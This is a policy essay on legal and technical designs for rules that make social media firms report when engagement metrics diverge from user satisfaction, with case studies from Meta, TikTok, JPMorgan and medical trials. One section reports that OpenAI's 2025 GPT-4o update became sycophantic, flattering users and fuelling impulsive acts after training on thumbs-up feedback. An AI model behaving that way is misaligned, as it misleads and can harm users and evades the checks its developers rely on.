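The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to silence it. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) explains that how strictly a court examines a disclosure law depends on what the firm has to disclose. In general, the government must meet strict scrutiny by proving that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Courts usually apply an intermediate test to commercial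 speech. The most lenient test applies to laws that require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a firm's own goods or services. Courts uphold such a law if it is reasonably related to a sufficient state interest and does not unduly burden the firm.

Two average scores with their sample sizes look like facts about the firm's own service. Courts have accepted comparable disclosures. In a case about a New York law, a federal appeals court reasoned that the existence of a platform's moderation policies is uncontroversial, even though the policies themselves may be controversial. Another appeals court let Florida require platforms to publish their content standards, though the Supreme Court later vacated that decision for other reasons.

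California lost two cases over laws that made companies report more than facts. One law required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The other required businesses to report whether their products could expose children to harmful content. In both cases, the same appeals court found that the state was compelling opinions, applied strict scrutiny and concluded that the requirements would probably fail. A divergence report would be more like these requirements if the firm had to explain why satisfaction fell or declare that its product had harmed people.

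If a legislature wrote its own definition of well-being into the law, firms could not choose a flattering outcome measure, but a firm could argue that the law forced it to express the state's view of what is good for users. A neutral question, such as how satisfied users are with the app, would be safer in court but would miss more kinds of harm. Moehring and colleagues say that they limited what platforms must disclose about their value metrics because of the First Amendment. They put a duty to measure harm to at-risk groups in their guidance for other countries. The freedom that the American bills leave to firms is therefore partly a legal precaution.

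The burden of a disclosure requirement matters even when the information is factual. The court in the Florida case objected to a separate requirement that platforms justify every post they remove, because they remove millions a day and damages could reach billions of dollars. An annual report is a far lighter burden, but the Minnesota holdout bill's damages of at least $5,000 per user might raise the same concern.

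The holdout may be harder to defend under the First Amendment than the report. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that platforms' choices about which views to convey are expressive. Thorburn and colleagues warn that forcing a platform to reorder posts for some users, even in a temporary experiment designed by academics, could violate the First Amendment. A mandatory holdout would force a platform to keep using a ranking it wants to replace. No court appears to have ruled on such a mandate.

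The Minnesota suit could clarify where measurement stands legally. NetChoice compares ranking algorithms to the decisions of newspaper editors and calls the law's reference to "the quality of content" too vague to follow, according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment, NetChoice Argues*. In July 2026, NetChoice's page on the case listed no filing after the complaint of 30 June 2025. The legal obstacle is largely American. Thorburn and colleagues think direct mandates for experimental access may be possible only in other jurisdictions.

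### What experiments on individual users miss

All of these arguments assume that a well-run holdout would reveal the harm. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, dispute this for effects on society as a whole, such as polarisation. They imagine researchers suddenly raising the demand on randomly chosen substations in a power grid. If the researchers pick only a few, the rest of the grid compensates and nothing fails, but if they pick enough to cause a blackout, it hits the treated and untreated substations alike. In both cases the two groups look the same, so the researchers wrongly conclude that demand has no effect on blackouts.

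Social media users depend on one another in a similar way. A holdout user's feed uses last year's ranking, but its posts come from people who have adapted to this year's. If the new ranking rewards angry posts and everyone starts writing them, the holdout group will read them too. Suppose that the true 1.5-point drop in satisfaction on the invented platform consists of 0.5 points from each user's own feed and 1 point from the angrier posts that everybody now sees. The comparison would show only the 0.5 points, and the 1-point rule would fire about 2% of the time, even though the firm had not gamed anything.

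Bak-Coleman and colleagues use this argument to reinterpret large experiments that Meta ran with outside academics. Changing people's feeds altered what they saw but had almost no detectable effect on their political attitudes. This might mean that feeds matter little for attitudes, or that a few months of a different feed, filled with posts from people who still had the normal one, could not undo or reveal what years of use had done.

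Another of their objections is that studies that take a platform away from people can miss its lasting effects. Someone who has used a language-learning app for years will lose little fluency in a week without it, but that does not prove that the app taught them nothing. This objection applies less to a frozen holdout, which spares its members new changes from the start and so does not depend on old harms reversing. It would still miss any harm that the platform had done before the freeze.

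To prevent users from affecting one another across groups, a platform would have to assign whole networks of friends and family to the same version. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no social media experiment that had done so. They recommend combining experiments with observational studies and models of how behaviour spreads through a network. This is sensible advice for researchers, but hard to apply to a reporting rule, which needs a single number to compare with a threshold. The effect of users on one another is a more serious problem for some outcomes than for others. A person's satisfaction with their own feed depends only partly on what others post, while polarisation is a property of a whole population. A trigger based on satisfaction could therefore be useful for monitoring satisfaction but give a regulator almost no information about polarisation.

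### Five questions on which the positions part

None of these groups has published a forecast for a divergence trigger, but their arguments imply different ones.

Supporters of mandated holdouts care least about whether a rule can hold the proxy metric fixed, because their design compares outcomes rather than engagement. Followers of Campbell and Strathern would expect a firm to start tuning for something the rule doesn't name, so that time spent levels off while, for instance, daily visits climb. Advocates of outside experiments would choose the metrics separately for each study. Industry critics would expect a fixed metric to become obsolete and trigger reports about problems that don't exist.

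The Knight-Georgetown group would trust the platform, within limits, to pick the outcome measure, provided that it publishes its choice and that auditors and independent surveys check the results. If that trust is justified, the platform's figures and the outside surveys should move together over the years. The sceptics predict that the platform's figures will improve while the surveys stay flat. Thorburn and Knott would expect researchers to find harms that the platform's own questions missed, and the industry would expect courts to reject any measure that embodies the state's opinion.

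The camps also disagree about whether a firm can keep a holdout valid. Moehring and colleagues predict that audited holdouts will remain comparable with the production group. Sceptics of targets predict that firms will slowly neglect the holdout and that auditors will notice late, if at all. Those who want outsiders to run the test would expect less contamination of the test groups, because outsiders have no stake in the result. Industry critics would expect the cost of maintaining the holdout to rise as the frozen product ages. If Bak-Coleman is right, even a perfectly maintained holdout would understate harms that spread between users.

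The English evidence bears most directly on timing, because hospitals brought in extra staff when they knew the government was measuring. Sceptics would therefore look for risky launches bunched just outside the measurement window. Continuous holdouts, with a new group each year, are meant to leave no unmeasured period, so their supporters would predict no bunching. Advocates of outside experiments could make bunching harder by not announcing when a test will begin. The industry would attribute any bunching to holidays and sales seasons, which firms already plan launches around.

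The last disagreement is about whether publishing the rule defeats it. The Knight-Georgetown group holds that publicity makes the policy work. Bevan and Hood's evidence suggests that reported drops in satisfaction would cluster just below the threshold, as ambulance response times did just below eight minutes. Outside experimenters could publish their methods without revealing which product change they would test next. CCIA fears that spammers and propagandists will game the ranking if they learn how it works, though they would learn very little from a published satisfaction threshold. Keeping the threshold secret would make it harder for a firm to stay just below it. But a firm that must report by law needs to know when the duty applies, and NetChoice is already challenging Minnesota's law as too vague.

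## Whether the optimised metric can be held fixed

A law can define the proxy metric as a named quantity, such as minutes spent in the app, or as whatever quantity the firm tunes its system to raise. A firm can get around the first definition by tuning the feed to something else, and the second by changing how it describes or computes its goal. In both cases the measured rise in the proxy shrinks, but users are no more satisfied than before.

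Since no divergence trigger is in force, nobody has caught a firm changing its optimised metric to avoid one. The evidence is arithmetic, the case of a bank that changed its risk model while over a limit, and internal documents on how Facebook replaced its main metric for its own reasons.

### Renaming and reweighting

On the invented platform, production users spend 4% more time in the app than holdout users and are 1.5 points less satisfied. Suppose holdout users average 60 minutes a day, including 40 on posts that the platform classes as valued, such as posts from close friends. Production users average 62.4 minutes, including 40.4 on valued posts, so their total time is 4% higher but their valued time is only 1% higher. If the platform declares that its metric is now "valued time", the difference falls below the 2% threshold and the firm owes no report, even though the feed has not changed.

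Valued time is a reasonable metric, and a better choice than total minutes for a team that wants to improve the feed. But it leaves out two of the 2.4 extra minutes, which went to posts outside the valued class and are the most likely to explain why people are less satisfied. As the platform gets better at distinguishing valued minutes from others, the rule becomes less likely to fire.

A firm can also change the weights in its ranking formula, or appear to change them while leaving the ranking the same. Many recommender systems score each post by multiplying several predictions by weights and adding the results. If a law defined the proxy as the signal with the largest weight, the firm would want the weight on viewing time to look small. It could measure viewing time in seconds instead of minutes, which would divide the weight by 60 without affecting the ranking. This would work unless the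 law multiplied each weight by its signal's standard deviation, as Moehring and colleagues propose, which would cancel the change of unit.

| Signal | Stated weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted viewing time, in minutes | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| The same signal, in seconds | 0.01 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Predicted chance that the user would call the post worthwhile | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

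After scaling, viewing time matters three times as much as the survey prediction, whatever the units. The stated weights make the survey prediction appear to matter 400 times as much as viewing time in seconds.

The remedy deals with units but leaves the platform other ways to game the trigger. It could replace viewing time with six nearly identical signals, such as the chance of watching for 10 seconds, 20 seconds and so on. Each would have a scaled weight of about 0.2, half that of the survey prediction, though together they would influence the feed as much as viewing time did. The platform could also favour long videos earlier, when it picks a small pool of candidate posts for ranking. Predicted viewing times within the pool would then vary less. If their standard deviation fell from 2 minutes to half a minute, the scaled weight would fall from 1.2 to 0.3, even though viewing time still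 largely decided what people saw. An auditor would have to group related signals and fix the pool of posts over which the firm computes the standard deviation.

The trigger's threshold has a similar weakness because it is a percentage. A platform could define an "engagement score" as minutes per day plus 180. If the holdout group averaged 60 minutes and the production group 62.4, their scores would be 240 and 242.4, so a 4% rise in minutes would appear as a 1% rise in the score. A threshold in standard deviations would prevent this, since adding a constant to everyone's score does not change how much the scores vary.

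### Mixing surveys into the proxy

Platforms can predict how a user would answer a question about a particular post, such as whether it was worth their time, and use the prediction in ranking. Moehring and colleagues encourage this, because a survey answer is a clearer sign of what someone wants than a click. This creates a problem for a divergence trigger, because the proxy then contains part of the outcome.

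Suppose the platform replaces time spent with an index that averages the percentage change in time and the percentage change in satisfaction. Time spent rises 4% and satisfaction falls from 72.7 to 71.2, or about 2.1%. The index therefore rises by (4 − 2.1) / 2, or just under 1%, and the rule does not trigger a report. With this kind of proxy, greater harm makes a report less likely, because a larger fall in satisfaction lowers the index. If satisfaction had fallen twice as far, the index would not have risen.

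The draft bills would allow an extreme case in which the same predicted survey answers serve as both proxy and outcome, so the gap between them is always zero. A law could prevent this by requiring that the rule's proxy consist only of logged behaviour and its outcome only of survey answers people actually gave. The platform could still rank posts by predicted survey answers.

### Public metrics and team metrics

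A firm can keep its reported metric unchanged while judging its teams by a different one. Testimony from two trials in 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to find out what a firm's targets are.

Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress that he did not give Instagram's team goals to increase the time people spent on the app. In a Los Angeles trial over whether Instagram and YouTube addict children, the plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors internal "milestones" for daily use per user, rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). Zuckerberg answered that the company once had such goals but had dropped them to focus on "utility and value". Huamani and Ortutay (2026) wrote in *Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to protect kids online* that the documents seemed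 to contradict what he had told Congress. Lee (2026) reported in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* that Zuckerberg, in a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, agreed that time spent had been one of the major engagement goals and said that the company had focused on other metrics since about 2017.

These accounts may be compatible. A milestone can be a finance department's forecast, a team's goal, or a forecast that managers come to treat as a goal. The documents alone do not prove that Meta misled anyone. But a law that made firms disclose the metrics they use to judge product teams might not cover a milestone, even though a planned 15% rise in daily use looks much like a target for time spent.

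Zuckerberg also called time spent a proxy for whether people find the platform valuable, assuming that people use valuable things more. A divergence trigger would test that assumption, but a firm that sincerely believes it may see no reason to track time spent and value separately.

### Rankings that a model learns

Some platforms no longer rank posts with a formula that people can read. Moehring and colleagues describe how engineers write rules that give a value to each kind of past behaviour, such as a like or a follow, then train a neural network to predict the value of showing a given post to a given user. The network's output sets the order of the feed, and there is no list of weights to publish.

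People still choose the goal when they write the rules that assign the values. Moehring and colleagues therefore propose that the platform report how it built those training labels. If the system learns by trial and error, the platform would report the system's reward function, the formula for the score the system learns to maximise. If one model feeds another, the platform would have to disclose the data behind both. Otherwise it could hide viewing time inside a "quality score" produced by a separate model.

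Even complete training code shows only what the engineers set the model to optimise. Suppose a platform labels a visit as good if the user comes back the next day. The network may learn to promote arguments because they bring people back, and time spent may rise as people argue, even though the label does not include it. An inspector who read the code would correctly conclude that the platform was optimising for return visits, but would need user data to find out that the feed had become more quarrelsome.

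### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the bank redefined a risk measure while it was over its limit. The measure was value at risk, or VaR, which estimates how much a portfolio could lose in a day, leaving aside the very worst days. Banks compute VaR with their own models and set limits on it.

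JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits and held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies will repay their debts. In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Senior executives temporarily raised the bank-wide limit to $140 million while the office hurried a new VaR model through internal approval.

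The new model took effect at the end of the month and cut the office's VaR overnight from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach and left room for another $29 million of VaR. During the first quarter of 2012 the traders tripled the derivatives portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

Analysts at the bank had argued that the old model overstated risk, so the change was not simply a pretext. But the new model depended on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand. The bank's review later found that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which roughly halved the estimated volatility. In April the bank reported an average first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the office. In May it withdrew the new model and restated the figure as $129 million.

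Traders must keep VaR, a measure of risk, below a limit, while engineers try to raise a proxy metric. A divergence trigger has the same weakness, though. The VaR limit stayed at $95 million throughout, but the firm controlled how VaR was calculated. There are usually several defensible models for calculating such a number, and a firm in breach has a strong reason to prefer one that gives a lower answer. It may also check that model less carefully than one that gives a higher answer.

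### Facebook's move to meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook chooses friends over publishers* (Axios, 2018) reported that the company would also stop using time spent as a measure of success. Zuckerberg gave users' well-being as the reason, citing research that passively watching videos did people less good than interacting with friends and family. He expected time spent to fall. At the end of the month Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had cut it by roughly 5%. Earlier changes probably explain much of that drop, because the announcement was only about three weeks old.

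Facebook had a second, less publicised motive. In CNN Business, Metz described internal charts from late 2017 that showed users commenting, liking and resharing less than before. The company drew up its plan for the new metric that December. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) cited internal documents in which staff worried that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. The new metric gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment, with multipliers that depended on how the two users knew each other.

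Tests in August 2018 found that people spent less time on Facebook, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Facebook's researchers also learned that publishers and political parties were posting angrier material because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80%.

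A trigger that named time spent as the proxy would not have fired, because time spent fell, but one tied to the metric Facebook was tuning might have. Although comments were still declining, a slower decline than among users who had not received the change counts as a rise. Whether the trigger fired would also have depended on the survey question, since Facebook's 2018 comparison with a holdout group found no difference in general well-being.

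Facebook's change of goal weakens the argument for writing one named metric into law, because a rule tied to the old goal would have stopped working that same year. It would be unfair to call the change gaming. Facebook made it in public and for partly good reasons. The firm had no trigger to avoid, it accepted a loss of viewing time that it could have sold to advertisers, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful.

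### Running the old metric alongside the new

When a firm adopts a new proxy, the law could require it to keep computing the old one for both groups of users. The firm would have to report if either metric rose past its threshold while satisfaction fell. On the invented platform, time spent would still be up 4%, and the chance of a report would return to 98%. This would take little extra work, because platforms already log minutes for every user.

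If JPMorgan had reported VaR under both the old and new models in January 2012, the figures would have shown that the new model, not a safer portfolio, had halved the number. The public didn't see both figures until May. In Facebook's case, only the new metric would have provided the warning, so the rule needs both.

The duty would have to last at least as long as the holdout comparison. If it lapsed after six months, a firm could change its metric in January and report only the new one in December. The law would also need to fix how the firm counts a minute, including whether to count videos playing in the background or time spent in a linked messaging app. An auditor could check that the firm still counts the same way by running the old counting code on current data, as long as the firm kept that code working.

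Parallel running fails if neither metric covers what has increased, such as the number of visits per day. The regulator could add visits to the list, but only after learning that visits mattered to the firm.

### Notice, team targets and launch records

One way for a regulator to learn this is to require notice before a firm changes its metric, though JPMorgan's case suggests that notice may not be enough. The bank mentioned both the breach and the new model in routine messages to its main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Senate investigators found that the bank should have obtained the regulator's approval but didn't, and that the regulator failed to question a model that made the portfolio look much safer. Facebook also gave a form of notice in its 2018 announcement, but it told the public about the well-being motive and left out the decline in engagement.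 A notice would be more useful if it had to include figures from both the old and new metrics for the same users over the same period.

Requiring notice can also give a regulator more detail than it can review. Moehring and colleagues estimate that a platform may make dozens or hundreds of changes to its ranking algorithms in a year, and many of them adjust a weight. If every adjustment required notice, nobody would read the notices closely. Limiting notice to changes in the "main" metric would let the firm decide which metric that is.

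Disclosing team targets would make it easier to identify the metrics a firm optimises. Many technology companies set each team an objective and a few numerical "key results", and may tie pay to them. Moehring and colleagues regard these key results as better evidence of a platform's priorities than a full list of its metrics, which can run to thousands. Auditors would still have to check for a second, private set of targets. Moehring and colleagues would also let authorities keep some targets confidential, such as those that would reveal a product before its launch.

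A metric used to veto launches can also matter more than a team's own targets. In April 2020 a Facebook team proposed to stop boosting posts that seemed likely to spread through long chains of reshares. According to a memo that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI. The team's job was to improve the quality of content, and its own targets might well have looked good, but what it could launch depended on a metric that was not its own.

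This is the strongest reason to infer a firm's objective from the changes it launches, using the experiment records that Lawfare recommends platforms keep. Suppose an inspector finds 100 tests in which time spent and satisfaction moved in opposite directions. The firm launched 45 of the 50 changes that raised time spent and lowered satisfaction, but only 5 of the 50 that did the reverse. The firm evidently prioritises time spent over satisfaction, whatever metric it publishes.

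Real records would seldom be so clear. Suppose 30 separate changes produced the invented platform's 1.5-point drop, each lowering satisfaction by 0.05 points. To detect that effect at two standard errors, the firm would need about two million survey answers in each group for every test. A realistic test would show a small gain in time spent and no visible effect on satisfaction, and a conscientious team would ship the change. The launch records would be accurate but show no sign of the harm. Only a comparison that combines the whole year's changes could show it. If a model retrains itself every day, the feed can also change without anyone deciding to launch anything.

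### Whether a fixed measure blocks improvement

Industry critics object that metrics need to change as firms learn, and Facebook's later decision to give reshares less weight in MSI supports this. That is a good objection to a law that forbids firms to change what they optimise, but a much weaker one to parallel running, which lets engineers optimise the feed for whatever they like as long as the firm keeps measuring the old metric.

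Facebook's reshare correction would probably not have triggered a report under such a rule, which requires the proxy to rise and satisfaction to fall. The change was likely to lower MSI as originally defined, and it reduced bullying and misinformation, so neither condition seems likely to have held. The rule would burden firms with a misleading report if an old metric rose for a harmless reason, such as the addition of long films, while satisfaction fell for an unrelated one.

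A legislature could also list many proxies from the start, such as minutes, visits, comments and notifications opened, and require a report if any of them rose while satisfaction fell. A firm would find it hard to keep all of them flat while its business was growing. But some item on a long list will nearly always have risen, so whether the firm had to report would depend almost entirely on the satisfaction score.

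## Who chooses the outcome measure

The firm usually produces the satisfaction score as well. It writes the survey question, decides whom to ask and picks which results to report, so it can make a bad year look harmless without changing any answers. There is more evidence on this kind of selection than on changes to the proxy metric. Court filings describe what several platforms measured but did not disclose, and medical researchers have counted how often the outcomes reported in published trials differ from those planned. This is only indirect evidence of how a firm would behave under a divergence trigger.

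### Picking the best result

Suppose the invented platform surveys satisfaction five times, each time asking 20,000 different users in each group, and reports only the best result. The true drop is 1.5 points, and each survey estimates it with a standard error of 0.25 points. The best of five independent estimates is on average 1.16 standard errors above the truth, so the reported change would average −1.5 + 1.16 × 0.25, or about −1.21 points. The rule would still fire about 89% of the time, because that is how often all five surveys would show a drop of more than a point.

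With about 980 answers in each group, the standard error is 1.13 points and the best of five surveys averages −0.19 points. A single survey of that size, honestly reported, would trigger a report about 26% of the time, while the best of five would trigger one about once in 800 tries.

The firm gains less if the same people answer all five questions, because the errors then tend to move together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the gain halves. But a firm that can choose among questions can gain even without sampling error, because the true effects can differ. Satisfaction with the app might fall by 1.5 points while satisfaction with life in general falls by 0.1 and users find the app slightly easier to use. A bigger sample wouldn't prevent the firm from choosing the most flattering question, and would only make that question's result more precise.

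The firm can also choose when to start counting. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how Twitter tested whether user-written fact-checking notes slow the spread of misleading posts. The researchers measured how far engagement fell after a note appeared, by which time most of the sharing had already happened. If 80% of a post's shares come before the note and the note halves the rest, the platform can correctly report either a 50% reduction in shares after the note or a 10% reduction in total shares.

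A firm that can set the standard of proof for each study can also make benefits easier to establish than harms. In one study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance if there were no effect, rather than the usual 5%. When Meta worked with academics on possible harms around the 2020 US election, the researchers applied a stricter test that allowed for the number of outcomes they had examined, which is good practice when a study has many. Leaving the platform appeared to cut votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, a result that passed the usual test (p = 0.015) but failed the stricter one (p = 0.076).

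### Choosing whose answers count

An average can hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose teenagers make up 10% of the invented platform's users and lose 5 points of satisfaction over the year, while everyone else loses 0.2. The overall average falls by 0.68 points, which triggers the rule only about 10% of the time.

Platforms have data on how exposure to harmful content differs between groups of users. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), a study for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, compared the yearly risk assessments that Meta and TikTok publish under the EU's Digital Services Act with internal documents from American lawsuits over harm to young users. According to one internal Meta presentation, bullying, self-harm and violent content were more than twice as prevalent for teenagers as for the average user. The documents available at that stage of the lawsuits mostly supported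 the plaintiffs' case, and the companies pointed out that they had not yet had a full chance to answer it.

An average taken only over current users rises when unhappy users quit, and even a few departures can prevent a report. If the year's changes drive away 2% of the production group, who would have scored 25 out of 100, the measured gap shrinks from 1.5 points to less than 0.6, and the chance of a report falls from 98% to about 4%. A survey inside TikTok would have missed the people who had stopped using the app, half of whom, according to one of the plaintiffs' experts, cited time management as an issue in TikTok's own studies.

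The remedy is to survey everyone who was in each group on the first day, as medical trials do when they follow patients who stop taking the drug. Former users will answer less often, so the firm would also have to publish how many of them replied.

A firm might instead propose retention as its outcome measure, since every user who quits would count against the firm. But someone who opens an app each day to avoid breaking a streak counts as retained, however little they enjoy it. An internal Meta document called children of about 10 to 12 "special" because people who joined Facebook at that age stayed longest. Their long retention describes their value to the company, which officially bars anyone under 13. Retention is a useful check on a survey because it shows how many people the survey misses. If it were the only outcome measure, though, it would be too similar to time spent to reveal a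 gap between proxy and outcome.

Percentages also depend on what the firm divides by. Facebook reported that its own systems had found almost 96% of the 4.6 million items it removed for child sexual exploitation in the first quarter of 2025. That figure excludes any such items that Facebook didn't remove. If a platform hosts 1,000 such posts and removes 100, of which its own systems found 96, it can report a 96% detection rate even though 900 posts remain.

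### How TikTok judged its screen-time tool

TikTok introduced a tool that by default prompts users after 60 minutes of use in a day. According to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), internal documents show that the company measured the tool's success by whether media coverage of it improved public trust in TikTok. In tests, teenagers' average use fell 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent," as quoted in OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024).

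The tool looks much better if success means adoption. According to TikTok figures compiled by a plaintiffs' expert, between 77% and 91% of users had the daily reminder switched on from January 2024 to January 2025. Only about 1.5% had reminders to take a break, which users had to switch on themselves. The default setting explains most of the difference, and neither percentage measures whether anyone put the phone down.

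The evidence on time spent is also inconsistent. The same expert described tests in which TikTok's screen-time tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends, many times the drop OPB reported. The figures may come from different tests or different sets of tools. In either case, management had limited how well the tools could work. According to Kentucky's complaint against TikTok, a senior executive was willing to accept a 5% drop in time spent among groups such as minors and excessive users. For a teenager who spends four hours a day on TikTok, 5% is 12 minutes.

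In a response quoted by NPR Illinois (2024), TikTok said it had voluntarily launched safety features such as parental controls and greater privacy for users under 16. That is true, but it does not show whether the features worked.

Other platforms have similar gaps. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) describes an internal Snap discussion in which the first goal given for the company's parental controls was to have a feature to show regulators, parents and the press. Plaintiffs say fewer than 0.33% of Snap's teenage users were enrolled. A YouTube document about goals for 2025 states, "We don't know if our break and bedtime reminders 'work'". Yet by 2019 YouTube had survey data on how many young users regretted the time they spent and how many lost sleep.

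The companies list many of these tools in their EU risk assessments but give few figures on whether they reduce harm. In a separate review, the civil society group ECNL (2026) also criticises the assessments for lacking relevant metrics and evidence. EU law requires the largest platforms to adopt effective measures against the risks they identify but doesn't specify which figures would prove a measure effective. The companies have mostly supplied descriptions and raw counts, such as the number of Europeans who had filtered keywords on TikTok (2.6 million).

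### Meta's unpublished survey

Meta asked almost 240,000 Instagram users about bad experiences on the app, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary of unsealed documents by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Among users aged 13 to 15, 19% reported seeing unwanted nude images. About 8% had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to do so on Instagram, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026).

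These figures became public through a lawsuit. In a 2025 deposition reported in Geo News' *Meta survey found 19% of teens on Instagram saw unwanted nude images*, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said that Meta does not generally share survey results and that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic". A Meta spokesman stressed that the figure came from what users said, not from a review of posts. But in July 2026, former engineering director Arturo Béjar told a Tennessee jury that Meta had restricted the findings of a large study of young users' harmful experiences, apparently this survey, even inside the company (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*).

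Mosseri has a point about surveys, because people misremember what they saw and when, and they disagree about what counts as harmful. But only the user can say whether an image was unwanted, so a company that rejects self-reports cannot measure this harm directly.

Platforms more often publish the share of views that are of posts that break their rules, as YouTube does, and that figure can look reassuring even when survey results do not. Suppose one view in 1,000 is of such a post and each teenager sees 100 posts a day. If the bad posts are spread evenly, about half the teenagers will see at least one in a week. The platform can describe the same feed as 99.9% clean or as exposing half its teenagers to prohibited content every week. If the law let the firm choose, the firm would probably report the first figure.

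### Project Mercury and the studies that stop

In 2020 Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happened when people stopped using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The school districts suing Meta allege that it then called off further work, did not publish the findings, and declared internally that negative media coverage of the company had tainted them.

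Meta's spokesman replied that the study was flawed. Fast Company reported him as saying the company was disappointed that the study failed to overcome "expectation effects", in which people feel better because they expect to. According to the court filing, some of Meta's staff disagreed that media coverage had influenced the findings.

The objection is reasonable, because nobody can give up Facebook without knowing it, so a study of this kind has no equivalent of a placebo. (A holdout group is less exposed to this problem, because its members usually don't know they are in one.) But Meta could have tried to design a better study. Why it stopped is still in dispute, and the filings give mainly the plaintiffs' side.

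A firm can mislead itself and others by raising such objections only when it dislikes the result. Suppose the true drop is 1.5 points, and the firm runs many surveys with 980 answers per group but abandons each one that shows a drop of a point or more. It may have a plausible technical reason every time. About a third of the surveys remain, and the average drop among them is 0.26 points. An auditor who checked each remaining survey would find nothing wrong with it.

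### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Favourable measures can also mislead a firm that isn't trying to hide anything. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

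OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that score well on a mix of signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, though the company had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test and launched the model. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it three days later.

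A divergence trigger based on the A/B test would not have fired. The test's metrics included thumbs-up ratings, which were also part of the model's training reward, so the proxy and the supposed outcome rose together. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. The only detailed account of the episode is the company's own, but a firm trying to look good is unlikely to have invented the testers' warnings. The episode is a problem for anyone who wants to write fixed outcome measures into law, because a list drawn up in 2024 might well have omitted sycophancy too.

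### Outcome switching in medical trials

Medicine has tried to solve this problem with pre-registration, in which researchers record their measures, sample, time frame and analysis before they collect any data. Many countries require researchers to register clinical trials and name the outcomes in advance. Hundreds of journals also endorse the CONSORT guidelines, which require published trials to report every planned outcome and declare any change.

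*COMPare*, a University of Oxford study, checked whether this works. It covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, and compared the outcomes in each article with those on record before the trial began. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT.

- 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies that broke the guidelines.
- The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes, the ones that matter most to a trial's conclusion, and 55% of the secondary ones.
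- They added 365 new outcomes without saying so, more than five per trial. Researchers declared only about 14% of the outcomes they added.

The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days, and two of the five journals rejected every letter they received. Some editors defended the changes. One response was that planned outcomes "can be suboptimal or wrong". That is true, but CONSORT already allows researchers to change an outcome as long as they say so.

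COMPare did not examine motives, and many of the changes may have been careless or harmless. An earlier review found eight studies of the effect of switching outcomes, and in about half of the trials the switch favoured statistically significant results. COMPare also cannot show how much worse reporting would be without registration. It does show that a public record and a promise are not enough when nobody is responsible for comparing the record with the article. Some editors thought that readers or the registries should do this.

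A regulator would have an easier task than COMPare's researchers, who needed between one and seven hours to check each trial. A divergence trigger would produce perhaps one filing per platform per year, and the regulator could refuse an incomplete one. COMPare's letters suggest a simple format for these filings. In their letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Drysdale, Dale and Goldacre enclosed a table of every planned outcome, marked "data not reported" wherever the article had left one out. If a platform had to fill in a table like this, anyone could see which results were missing.

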